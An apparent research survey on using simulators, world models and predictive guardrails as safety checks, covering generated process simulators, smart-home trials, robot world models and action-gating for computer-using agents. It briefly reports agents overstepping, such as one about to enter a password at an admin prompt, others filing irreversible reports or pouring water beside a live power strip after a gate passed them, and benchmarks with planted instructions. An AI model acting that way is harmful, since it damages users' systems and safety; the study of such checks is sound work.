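Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. In two of the tests on blood bicarbonate, the prediction that the bounds refuted was closer to the recorded average than the one they did not refute. The bounds are narrow where doctors nearly always chose the tested treatment, so a small difference can be enough to refute a prediction, but where doctors seldom chose it, even a large difference may not be.

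The tests concern group averages, so they provide little information about any single patient. Cornish and colleagues also cut off each quantity at roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles of the recorded values to obtain finite worst-case values. This makes the averages insensitive to extreme readings, where a safety limit would usually lie. A safety test could instead check whether a limit was exceeded, which needs no cutting off because the outcome is yes or no. The method also assumes that the system has not changed since the data were recorded, in this case between 2001 and 2012.

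### Simulators written by language models

Confounding matters less when a language model writes a simulator from a document that states the rules, because the model doesn't have to infer them from what people chose to do. A history check can still miss errors in such a program. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz et al., 2026) describes a loan office where every applicant in the records took exactly one day to fill in a form. One generated program read each applicant's time from the records, ignored it and used one day for everybody. It reproduced every recorded outcome, and the platform that had generated it accepted it with a perfect score. When asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the program predicted a time that was a full day late, and it also gave wrong times for other applicants waiting for the same staff.

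The paper measures how common such errors are and tests a software library called Vouch as a remedy. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, wrote 62 simulators on three platforms for loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and IT operations. The researchers then asked what-if questions, each of which named a recorded run, one change to it and one outcome to predict. For example, when would a certain case finish if one technician were away from 8:00 to 12:00? In total, there were 7,056 pairs of a simulator and a question.

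A question like this has an exact answer only if chance plays out the same way in the original and the changed run. Reusing a random seed isn't enough, because one extra case would shift the random numbers that every later case receives. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues therefore attached each random number to a particular case and decision and printed it in the document. This makes the scoring precise, but it also makes the task easier than the one an agent would face, since a real business doesn't know next week's random events.

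The table compares three ways of deciding which answers to release. The platform's check accepts or rejects a whole program. The history check requires the program to reproduce the run in question exactly, and Vouch adds tests of the requested change. Coverage here is the share of all pairs for which the check releases an answer, so failed tests and abstentions both lower it.

| Check | Coverage | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers that are wrong |
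|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's own check | 90.0% | 6,352 | 277 | 4.4% |
| History check | 85.1% | about 6,005 | 207 | 3.4% |
| Vouch | 80.1% | about 5,650 | 5 | 0.1% |

The history check removed only a quarter of the wrong answers, leaving 207 of 277. According to the paper's abstract, Vouch removed 97.6%. That figure appears to be a share of the remaining 207, since 202 of 207 is 97.6%. As a share of all 277, the figure is 98.2%.

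### Tests aimed at the requested change

Vouch has no access to the correct answers, so it relies on metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a program's output must change when its input changes. In the two-link example, adding 10 gigabits per second of traffic while one link is out must raise the load on the other by the same amount, as long as the working link has room. An engineer can test this without knowing the correct load before or after the increase.

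The tests depend on the kind of change in the question:

- For a changed duration, Vouch gives a different case an extra hour of work. That case's results must change, and nothing earlier may change. The loan program that assumes one day for everyone fails this test.
- For an absent worker, that worker may not start any task during the absence.
- For a removed case, its records must disappear, and nothing before its arrival may change.
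- For an input to a step that never took place, nothing at all may change.

Vouch releases an answer only if the program reproduces the recorded run, no test fails, and at least one test that used the changed input passes. If a program has mishandled a kind of change before, Vouch also blocks later answers that depend on the same kind of change to the same target.

Changes to routing probabilities caused 195 of the 277 wrong answers. In one loan question, the new rule sent 30% of cases one way at a decision point and 70% the other. All six Claude-written loan programs from one platform had passed the history check, but all six answered that one case would finish after its recorded time of 47,253 seconds (about 13 hours). The correct answer was 207,014 seconds (more than 57 hours).

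Vouch caught the error by looking at a different case. The document gives the random number that determined each case's route. A number of 0.4, for instance, would send a case down the first route if that route's probability were 50%, but down the second if it were 30%. Under the new probabilities, one earlier case should have switched routes, but none of the six programs changed that case's records. The programs had ignored the stated probabilities, and the history check couldn't detect this because the probabilities never varied in the records.

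Extra tests helped only when they covered the kind of change in the question. A version of Vouch that changed randomly chosen kinds of input still released 205 wrong answers, almost as many as the history check alone. Of the 272 wrong answers that Vouch removed, 202 came from programs that had failed a test of the relevant kind of change, and the other 70 came from programs that had failed the history check, so Vouch did not lower its error rate by refusing whatever it couldn't test.

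Vouch reduced the number of wrong answers on only one platform. That platform produced 202 of the 207 wrong answers that passed the history check, and Vouch removed all 202. On the second platform, five wrong answers remained with either check, and programs from the third made no errors. Many of the wrong answers also came from a single fault, as with the six loan programs, so the 202 removals are not independent successes. Three open-weight models wrote much worse programs, with 69.6% of their answers wrong. Better tests can identify a bad simulator but can't make it useful, and Vouch released answers for only 4.2% of these models' pairs. Two of those answers were wrong.

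### What the tests cost

Vouch withheld 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1%. The history check withheld 277 of these, and the aimed tests withheld the other 153 while also removing 202 wrong answers. This tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent that can ask a person when the check blocks an action.

Vouch could have avoided blocking some correct answers. After a program failed a test about removing a particular machine, Vouch blocked every later answer about that machine, including many correct ones. Repeating the tests for each question blocked the same wrong answers and allowed 71 more correct ones, while the average number of extra program runs per question rose only from 1.54 to 1.92.

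Language models that judged the answers were less reliable than Vouch at the same coverage. On 2,028 of the answers, a judge built on Haiku let through 1.1% wrong answers, compared with 0.2% for Vouch. A second Haiku judge could run the program but did so for only 42% of the answers and judged the rest by reading. Judges built on Sonnet made no errors, but they were tested on at most 101 answers, too few to show that they are at least as good as Vouch.

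### When the rules change

People often want a simulator to predict what happens after they change the rules. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested this by adding one worker to a team. The loan office went from two appraisers to three, and the pharmacy from one pharmacist to two. The new document stated the change, but they kept the programs written for the old rules, and 47.1% of these programs' answers were wrong.

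Vouch released none of the answers, right or wrong, because every program failed the history check on every run under the new rules. This was safe but not useful, since a simpler method, which released an answer only if Haiku reached the same answer by reading the document, answered 47.4% of the questions without an error. Vouch's result also depended on recorded runs under the new rules. A business that added its third appraiser this morning has no such records, and checking the program against last month's records would show nothing wrong.

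When the researchers changed only the wording of the rules, Vouch released 72.1% of the answers, and none were wrong. The history check alone released 77.5%, including 35 wrong answers.

All of these error counts come from comparison with reference simulators, not with a live system. To check the references, the researchers compared them with other implementations. A separate program written from the same specification agreed with the reference on all 240 loan and pharmacy questions, and a second implementation agreed on all 216 manufacturing and IT questions. A wrong answer in this study is therefore one that departs from the written rules.

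The written rules may also fail to describe the real office. Suppose the appraisers in a loan office help one another when the queue gets long, but the rules don't include this. The generated program, the reference and the aimed tests would all leave it out too. A history check against the office's records could reveal the difference, but only if the queue had been long enough on one of the recorded days.

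## How often do simulator passes fail in the live system?

Counting false clearances directly requires paired trials, which run the same scenario in the simulator and on the live system. Few exist, because live trials are slow and nobody wants to run them where a failure would be dangerous. Researchers have therefore counted false clearances mostly where failures do little harm, such as when a lamp goes out a moment late or a robot arm drops a toy.

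### One lamp and four kinds of success

Zhan and colleagues ran SimuHome, a public simulator of smart homes, alongside a real home with ordinary smart lights and a camera pointed at them. A fixed script switched a single light on or off, waited for a set time and read the result. SimuHome passed all 240 trials on four different properties, but the real home gave four different results:

| Property | What it asks | Passes that failed in the real home | False clearance risk |
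|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Has the state changed by the time the command returns? | 240 of 240 | 100% |
| Observable effect | Does the camera see the change after the set delay? | 42 of 240 | 17.5% |
| Reported state | Does the home's software show the change after the set delay? | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| Settled state | Is the light in the right state once everything has settled? | 0 of 240 | 0% |

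Completion always failed because the command returned before the change had taken effect. All 42 failures of the observable effect occurred when the script switched a light off and checked it within a quarter of a second, while the lamp was still going dark. The software showed an outdated state only at the shortest delay, 0.05 seconds. Every light eventually reached the correct state.

If a simulator treats switching a light as one event, all four questions have the same answer, and "success" seems to cover them all. In a real home the change is a process, so the answers depend on when and where someone checks. Timing matters even inside SimuHome, where waiting three seconds before judging raised one agent's success rate at changing lights from 44% to 62%.

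The property a check should test depends on what happens next. If an agent's task is to leave the house dark overnight, the check should test the settled state, on which SimuHome made no errors. If an agent stops a saw and then unlocks the guard, it needs to know that the blade has stopped moving by the time the guard unlocks, and a pass on the settled state doesn't show that.

The 17.5% should not be read as the rate at which smart homes fail. It depends on the delays that the researchers chose, some of them far shorter than most agents would ever use, and a test with only one-second delays would probably have found no such failures. SimuHome also passed everything, so its verdict contained no information about which trials would fail. A gate that approved every command without a simulator would have had the same false clearance risk. (A second simulator, compared with the same recorded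 outcomes, never disagreed with SimuHome.)

### Measuring the real outcome

Half of each pair depends on the camera, which can also be wrong. Its readings counted as evidence in a session only if the brightness of a lit lamp and a dark one differed by at least 10 units and at least 20 times the usual variation between frames. Two early sessions failed these tests, one at dusk because the camera could not separate the two lamps, and one at midday because the lamp barely stood out against the daylight. When the evidence was missing or unqualified, the verdict was an abstention and did not count as agreement. The camera was also too slow to show which of two lights had changed first, so all 20 trials of that property ended in abstention.

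The home's own software is a poor substitute for the camera. After someone turned on a television by other means, the software kept showing the old state for at least 160 seconds in the two cases that Zhan and colleagues could time cleanly. Waiting a little longer solved the problem with the lamps, but it would not have helped here. A door sensor that opened and closed 20 times produced 85 recorded state changes.

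The 240 trials used a script so that both halves of each pair would contain the same action. A live agent may act differently in the simulator and in the house, in which case the simulator has not checked the action taken in the house. One agent, which plans first and then executes, issued the expected action in all 32 trials, and its failures resembled the script's: completion failed 32 times, the observable effect 12, the reported state 4 and the settled state never. Another agent, which decides step by step, issued the expected action in 23 of 32 trials, did something else in six and did nothing in three. Zhan and colleagues had required at least 80% of trials to match, so they did not report a false clearance risk for that agent.

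### Forecasting which passes will fail

Measuring every action on every device would take too long, so Zhan and colleagues tested whether failures in some trials could predict failures in others. They sorted their earlier trials by the property, the type of action (for instance, switching on or off) and the path that the command takes through the home. For each group they estimated the risk that a pass would fail as:

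(k + ½) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of passes in the group and k is the number that failed. Three failures in 10 passes give a risk of 32%. No failures in 10 give 4.5% instead of zero, which is sensible after so few trials. The researchers then froze this risk profile before collecting the test data.

In the test, a real door sensor triggers a real lamp. The profile's data included this path only with virtual devices. The passes came from the home's real control software running those virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the result concerns only the last step from software to hardware.

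To compare forecasts, Zhan and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower is better. These are the scores for the observable effect:

| Forecast | Natural light, 36 trials | Controlled light, 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (1% risk every time) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Path-only: failure rates for each path and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
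| Local lookup: past timings of each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Frozen risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Judged by the observable effect, 7 of the 36 simulator passes failed in the live system in the first round, and 31 of the 96 failed in the second. Assuming that every pass would succeed was the worst forecast in both rounds. The frozen profile beat the path-only forecast in all eleven sessions, three in the first round and eight in the second. The path-only forecast ignores whether the light is being turned on or off, and the failures depended heavily on that.

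The eleven wins are weaker evidence than they sound. If the two forecasts were equally good and the sessions were independent, the chance of winning all eight sessions would be 1 in 256. But all eight took place on one day in one home, and six produced exactly the same pattern of twelve outcomes. The researchers also designed the second round after seeing the first, so they call the combined count descriptive.

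The local lookup beat the profile in seven of the eight controlled sessions. Curtains kept the light constant in these sessions, so each device behaved much as it had before and its past timings were a good guide. The profile scored better under changing daylight, but with only three sessions the difference could be chance. An operator who has measured a device under the present conditions should probably use those measurements. A profile is more useful for a combination of device and conditions that nobody has measured.

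### Two other buildings

Zhan and colleagues repeated the lamp test in an office (120 trials) and in a second home with equipment from a different vendor (80 trials, software only). Neither site had any false clearances on completion, reported state or settled state. In the first home, completion had failed in every trial, a false clearance risk of 100%.

The difference came from how the lamp's software reports changes. At both new sites, it records a new state only after the device acknowledges the command, so it cannot report a change too early. Some other equipment in the second home reports the new state 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device reaches it. SimuHome does not model either behaviour. The device's documentation may therefore be a better guide to whether a pass will hold in a new building than many additional simulated trials.

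The zero counts at these two sites do not cover the observable effect, the property that had failed 42 times in the first home. The test abstained on it because neither site's camera could time changes of less than a second.

### Robot policies inside learned video models

Robotics has many more paired results, but most of them compare success rates instead of individual verdicts. A developer gives a robot policy an image of the starting scene. The policy chooses an action, a world model generates video of what follows, and the policy chooses its next action from that video. A person or another model judges from the video whether the task succeeded. After many runs, the developer compares the policy's simulated success rate with its rate on a real robot.

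The Pearson correlation is the usual summary of the relationship between simulated and real rates. It equals 1 when a plot of one against the other falls exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relation.

Robotics researchers had mostly used video models of robot manipulation for tasks with little contact and for testing whether a policy follows instructions, as in Google DeepMind's 2025 evaluation of its Gemini robot policies with the Veo video model. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, used tasks in which small contact errors decide the outcome, such as stacking blocks or folding a towel. They note that earlier video models for manipulation, including WorldGym (2025), learned almost entirely from human demonstrations. They built 18 policies of deliberately uneven quality and ran each one 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in each world model. The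 correlation between results in their own world model and on the real robot was 0.877.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even closer match. The study used six policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies on real robots, with 90 real sessions for each policy. The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the correlation between them was 0.983. GPT-5 judged whether the generated videos showed success.

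Their test was easier in one respect than a check before execution. The world model received the commands the policy had already issued on the real robot, so the policy never had to react to generated images. A real robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again, so the recorded commands can contain a clue that the first attempt failed. A check before execution has no such clue, because the robot has not moved yet.

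In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also replayed recorded commands, but they took their reference outcomes from another simulator, RoboTwin. Their correlation of 0.964 measures how well a learned simulator reproduces an engineered one, and doesn't account for RoboTwin's own errors. The test was also easier than one on an unfamiliar robot would be, because DreamTrue's training data included RoboTwin recordings.

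| Study | Policies | Reference outcomes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 18 | 360 runs on a real robot | 0.877 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 540 runs on real robots | 0.983 |
| Li and colleagues (DreamTrue) | 4, on three tasks in two settings | 240 runs in another simulator | 0.964 |

These correlations can't be used to rank the world models, because the tests differ too much. Policies that range from hopeless to excellent are easier to put in order than policies of similar quality. Chance also affects the results of the real trials. A policy that succeeds half the time on average will show a success rate between 30% and 70% in most sets of 20 runs, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1 in the test by Yin and colleagues.

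### Why the errors lean towards success

Several of these studies found that world models make tasks look easier than they are. When Yin and colleagues replayed recorded commands in models trained on human data, the most common error was what they call "hallucinated success". For example, the real gripper misses the carrot, but the generated video shows it going into the bowl.

The cause is a form of the action-coverage gap specific to robotics. People who record demonstrations try to do the task properly, so the data contain thousands of good grasps and few bad ones. To get more failures, Yin and colleagues used a vision-language model to generate tasks from a view of the table, and a robot policy attempted them. The tasks were often worded slightly oddly, which made the policy behave unpredictably and produced slips, collisions and missed grasps. The system could run for up to eight hours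 without supervision.

They then compared two world models, each trained on six hours of data, one using demonstrations and the other using robot play. On successful actions, their errors were almost equal (0.084 for the demonstration model and 0.082 for the play model, on a perceptual scale where lower is better). On missed grasps, the errors were 0.080 and 0.066. A test set of only successful demonstrations would have shown hardly any difference between the models, although the play model was clearly better at predicting missed grasps, the kind of failure a safety check is meant to catch.

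A third model was trained on six hours of varied data, recorded while people controlled the robot and moved objects about freely. Despite this variety, it was the worst of the three at predicting policies' success rates and often produced blurred video, perhaps because people playing with the robot move its arm in ways that no policy does.

Tu and colleagues found a similar bias in other models. They estimated, from each generated video, which commands the robot seemed to be following. For the model OSCAR, the gap between the estimated and real commands was 60% larger on failed runs than on successful ones. Given the commands for a bad grasp, such a model can generate a video of something closer to a good one.

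Tu et al. and Li et al. both tried to correct this without recording new failures. They altered the commands of successful runs, for instance by moving the end point of a reach or opening the gripper too early, and had the world model generate video of the result. Nobody knows the true outcome of an altered command, so they rewarded the model for videos that looked physically plausible. Before this training, DreamTrue followed altered commands accurately, but people found implausible interactions, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it, in 48% of 160 videos. After training, the share fell to 6%.

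Plausibility is a weaker standard than accuracy. If a gripper closes on the rim of a wet glass, the glass may hold or slip. A video of either would look plausible, but only one will happen on the real robot. This kind of training can remove objects that float upwards for no reason, but it gives the model no new information about how slippery the glass is.

### What a high correlation leaves open

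A correlation measures whether simulated and real success rates rise together along a line. It doesn't measure whether they are equal. Suppose four policies each make 100 attempts, and a world model overestimates every success rate by 20 points:

| Policy | Real successes | Simulated successes | Simulated successes that must be false | As a share of simulated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | At least 20 | 67% |
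| B | 30 | 50 | At least 20 | 40% |
| C | 50 | 70 | At least 20 | 29% |
| D | 70 | 90 | At least 20 | 22% |

The correlation is exactly 1, so a developer who only wants to pick the best policy can rely on this model. But for policy A, a gate that allowed every attempt that succeeded in simulation would be wrong at least two times in three.

If a simulator always overestimates success by 20 points, a developer who has measured that error can subtract it. Statisticians can also combine a few real runs with many simulated ones to put an interval around the result. In practice, overestimates are less regular. In the RoboTwin test, the line Li and colleagues fitted to Ctrl-World's results predicts 18% for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, but 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Ctrl-World overestimated the weak policies most, although they most need an accurate check.

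Even a perfectly corrected success rate would not show whether a particular action will succeed. If a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and a world model predicts 50 successes at random, the rates match exactly, but on average half of the predicted successes are false clearances.

Li and colleagues are unusual in publishing results for individual episodes as well as rates. Their 240 episodes contained 96 successes and 144 failures.

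| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across 24 combinations of task, policy and setting | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Average overestimate of the success rate | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Episodes predicted to succeed | 109 | 97 |
| Of these, episodes that failed | 26 (24%) | 12 (12%) |
| Episodes predicted to fail | 131 | 143 |
| Of these, episodes that succeeded | 13 (10%) | 11 (8%) |

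About one in eight of the actions DreamTrue passed went on to fail, although the correlation and average error alone would make the model look nearly perfect. It wrongly predicted 12 successes and 11 failures in 240 episodes, so its errors nearly cancel and its average overestimate is close to zero.

The 12% false clearance risk would change with the policies being tested, and most attempts in this test failed. If only 10% of attempts failed and DreamTrue's error rates on successful and failed attempts stayed the same, the risk would fall to about 1%. Those error rates might change, since a good policy's failures are likely to be subtler than a bad one's. On a real robot, the risk would also depend on whatever RoboTwin leaves out.

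Tu and colleagues do not report how many of their 540 individual verdicts were right, but they did test whether their world model helps a policy choose single actions. At each step, the policy proposed four actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and a separate scoring model picked the best. On 90 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%, or two extra tasks if the policy tried each task once. The scoring model or a lack of variety among the four actions may partly explain why the gain was small. Still, the world model helped very little in choosing between actions, even though it estimated the success rates of whole policies to within a few points.

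A larger study scores individual episodes but mixes two questions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, collected 324,000 generated video segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition. An episode takes 20 to 30 segments, so this amounts to somewhere between 11,000 and 16,000 complete episodes. Three people scored each one against a real recording:

| Score | Outcome matches the real one | Video quality |
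|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Good |
| 2 | Yes | Flawed |
| 1 | No | Good |
| 0 | No | Very poor |

An average of 2 on this scale could mean that every outcome was right but every video was slightly flawed, or that two thirds of the episodes scored 3 and one third scored 0, and so a third of the outcomes were wrong. A score of 1 or 0 can mean either a false success or a false failure, but only a false success is a false clearance. To estimate the risk of acting on a pass, a reader would need the outcomes reported separately from the scores.

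Ma and colleagues conclude that how well a world model works as an evaluator depends more on following the robot's actions consistently over a long run than on producing realistic images over a short one. This fits the hallucinated successes that Yin and colleagues found.

### Forecasts for language models

ToolEmu is a 2024 system in which an LLM imitates the tools that an agent calls. Zhan and colleagues point out that its developers examined whether the failures it finds could plausibly happen with real tools. A good result means that few of the alarms are false, but it doesn't show how many actions look harmless in the imitation and do damage with the real tools.

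*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier traffic to forecast how common a behaviour will be. Comparing the forecast with the rate seen after release tests its calibration over a whole population of conversations. Suppose the forecast is 20 harmful answers in every 100,000 conversations, and the developer later finds that rate. The forecast was right and would have been a sound basis for deciding whether to release the model. But the simulated failures may have come from questions about medicine and the real ones from requests to delete files, so the forecast can't be used to judge whether a particular deletion is safe.

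## Do outcome predictions make language-model agents safer?

A language model can also predict the result of a single action, such as deleting a folder. This is useful for computer-using agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, because most websites and desktop programs have no engineered simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a language model learns something about how events follow from one another as it learns to predict text, and that further training on records of actions and their results improves its predictions.

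A safety check built this way, called a predictive guardrail, also has to judge whether the predicted result breaks a rule. A reactive guardrail judges the action only from the current screen.

### How SafePred checks an action

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a predictive guardrail for computer-using agents. Before each action, a language model acting as the simulator receives a text version of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. In a single response it gives:

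- how the screen will change
- the longer-term effect, such as progress on the task or damage that is hard to undo
- any rules the action would break, and why
- a risk score
- advice on a safer action, if the proposed one breaks a rule

SafePred blocks any action that scores above 0.7, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps leading to the longer-term effect, so it avoids compounding error, but a reviewer has no intermediate predictions to check.

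In one test, the agent had written a script that needed administrator rights. The simulator predicted that the agent would run it and type the word "password" at the password prompt. It gave the action a score of 0.8, and SafePred blocked it. On its next attempt, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

One of SafePred's rules requires every action to serve the task. When an agent kept clicking the same bookmark button without result, the harmless click also scored 0.8. A high score can therefore mean that an action is useless rather than dangerous, which may help explain why SafePred raises task success as well as safety.

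### The case for looking ahead

The main argument for predictive guardrails is that some actions cause harm only later. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that gets a project running by changing the version of Python that the whole operating system uses. A reactive guardrail would probably pass this as a routine upgrade. The package manager and other services then stop working, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. Deleting log files also breaks nothing immediately, but auditors later have no records to trace.

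Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the simulator. They used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, along with web tasks from WASP, in which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent.

| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard (reactive) | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: followed the safety rules | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
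| WASP: followed the safety rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

Most of this improvement concerns immediate risks, because Chen and colleagues count every planted instruction as one. Only 44 of the 100 desktop tasks involve delayed risks. Without a guardrail the agent already followed the rules in 41 of them, and with SafePred it did so in all 44. A general safety warning in the agent's prompt also achieved 44, but that agent completed only one task. SafePred's agent completed about 11, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. (The paper gives a success rate of 35% on these tasks, which repeats the figure for all 100. Its other results imply 25%.)

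Compliance on these tasks fell back to 93% when Chen and colleagues removed either the long-term prediction or the plan revision. Both parts may be necessary, but the evidence is a difference of three tasks, and a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules. The argument for looking ahead is sound, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks rarely include delayed harm, so these tests barely measure how well SafePred looks ahead.

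SafePred's advantage was also small when it only had to label the steps of recorded web tasks as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The larger difference in live tasks may come from the advice that follows a warning. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000. Tasks took about three times as long with either SafePred or HarmonyGuard as with neither.

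### Advice and blocking compared

SafePred predicts, advises and blocks, so its overall results can't show which of these helps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* compares a setting without prediction to an advisory setting and a blocking setting. In the advisory setting, the agent may ask for a prediction and is free to ignore it. In the blocking setting, a gate checks each eligible action, sends rejected ones back for revision, and checks the revised actions in the same way.

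The researchers tested four agents on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Each agent's underlying model also served as its simulator. For digital workflows, the safety adherence score starts at 100 and drops when the agent oversteps its permissions or leaks information. For household tasks, safe success is the percentage of runs that verifiably met both the goal and the safety conditions. Each cell lists results for no prediction, advice and blocking, in that order.

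| Agent | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: task completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

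In digital workflows, blocking made every agent safer but sometimes reduced task completion. For example, GPT-5.6-Terra's safety adherence rose 5.78 points, but its task completion fell 4.66 points. In the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash completed more tasks safely with blocking. Advice alone had little consistent effect in either environment.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never called the prediction tool in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower in the advisory setting than in the no-prediction baseline. That drop must come from chance or from the tool being available. On digital workflows, three separate no-prediction baselines for Qwen3.5-27B ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 2.7 points from blocking on those workflows is not much larger than that 2-point range.

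Blocking improved Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence less when a different model served as the simulator. The gain was 8.3 points with its own model making the predictions, 2.7 with Gemini-3.7-Flash, and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Blocking also increased average token use by a factor of 6.3 on digital tasks, from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per task, and by a factor of 3.15 on household tasks. Each check processes the history and the rules again, and each rejection leads to another proposal and check.

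### Accurate predictions that miss the risks

The same study tested seven simulators on recorded runs, asking whether each action would break a rule. Overall accuracy was often fairly high even when the simulator missed many of the risky actions. As with verdict fidelity, the many safe actions keep the score high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and compare two hypothetical simulators:

| | Risky actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Risk recall |
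|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 10 of 50 | 10 | 95% | 20% |
| Simulator B | 40 of 50 | 100 | 89% | 80% |

Risk recall is the share of risky actions that the simulator flags. Simulator A is more accurate but misses four risks in five.

The researchers also tested the simulators on later actions, up to the sixth in a digital workflow and the third in a household task, counting the proposed action as the first. For several simulators, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Predicting step by step did not reliably fix this. With the full rules available, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate on the sixth action when it predicted each step in turn, but it caught fewer risks than when it judged that action directly. The model presented in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) was built to predict how agents' environments change, and its recall held up comparatively well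 when it judged later actions directly.

This fall in recall is only an indirect measure of how well simulators predict delayed harm, because they have to predict the agent's future choices as well as the effects of those choices. In the study's example, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary and then publishes it with personal details. The risk label belongs to the third action, which the agent has not yet chosen when it opens the report. A gate that checks every action can still stop the publication when the agent proposes it. In the Python upgrade, by contrast, the harmful action is the one under review and only its effects come later.

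### Changing the feedback

To check whether a prediction's content matters, the researchers altered the feedback in the blocking setting. In one test on digital workflows, they replaced the simulator's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence rose from 85.1 with normal feedback to 88.6 with the unrelated text, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

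According to the study, this suggests that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions. However, the gate still used the simulator's original verdict, so the test shows only that this agent could stay safe without the explanation. The agent still needed the explanation to find an acceptable way to finish the task. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, unrelated text lowered both scores.

Another test reversed the verdict, so that the gate passed actions the simulator rated risky and blocked those it rated safe. A further test replaced the prediction with a real result by running the proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. Each cell shows safety adherence, then task completion.

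| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

The reversed gate produced the highest safety scores for all three agents, probably because most proposed actions were harmless, so the gate blocked nearly everything. An agent that never acts would score 100 for safety adherence because it breaks no rules.

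A rise in safety is therefore weak evidence that a simulator predicts well unless task completion also holds up. Normal predictions do better on this test. With them, Qwen3.5-27B gained 8.3 points of safety and lost 1.2 points of completion, which indiscriminate blocking would be unlikely to achieve. The study didn't include the most direct comparison, a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random.

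Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash were no safer with real sandbox results than with predicted ones. Wrong predictions about single actions were therefore probably not the main cause of their remaining violations, and a more accurate simulator might not help them much. Gemini-3.7-Flash gained about 10 points with real results, which suggests that its predictions had been limiting its safety.

### From a warning to a safer action

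A correct warning only helps if the agent responds to it well. In the advisory setting on digital workflows, agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88% to 95% of the responses, but corrected unsafe actions at rates of 0% to 20%.

Some agents treated a low risk score as confirmation of what they had already decided to do. One had drafted a compliance report and asked for a prediction because filing it could not be undone. The simulator returned a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

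Blocking didn't always solve this problem. In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the simulator's feedback was to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the environment didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, but the simulator now estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, partly because pouring was the point of the task. The gate allowed the action, the agent poured the water with the strip still live, and the run failed its safety check.

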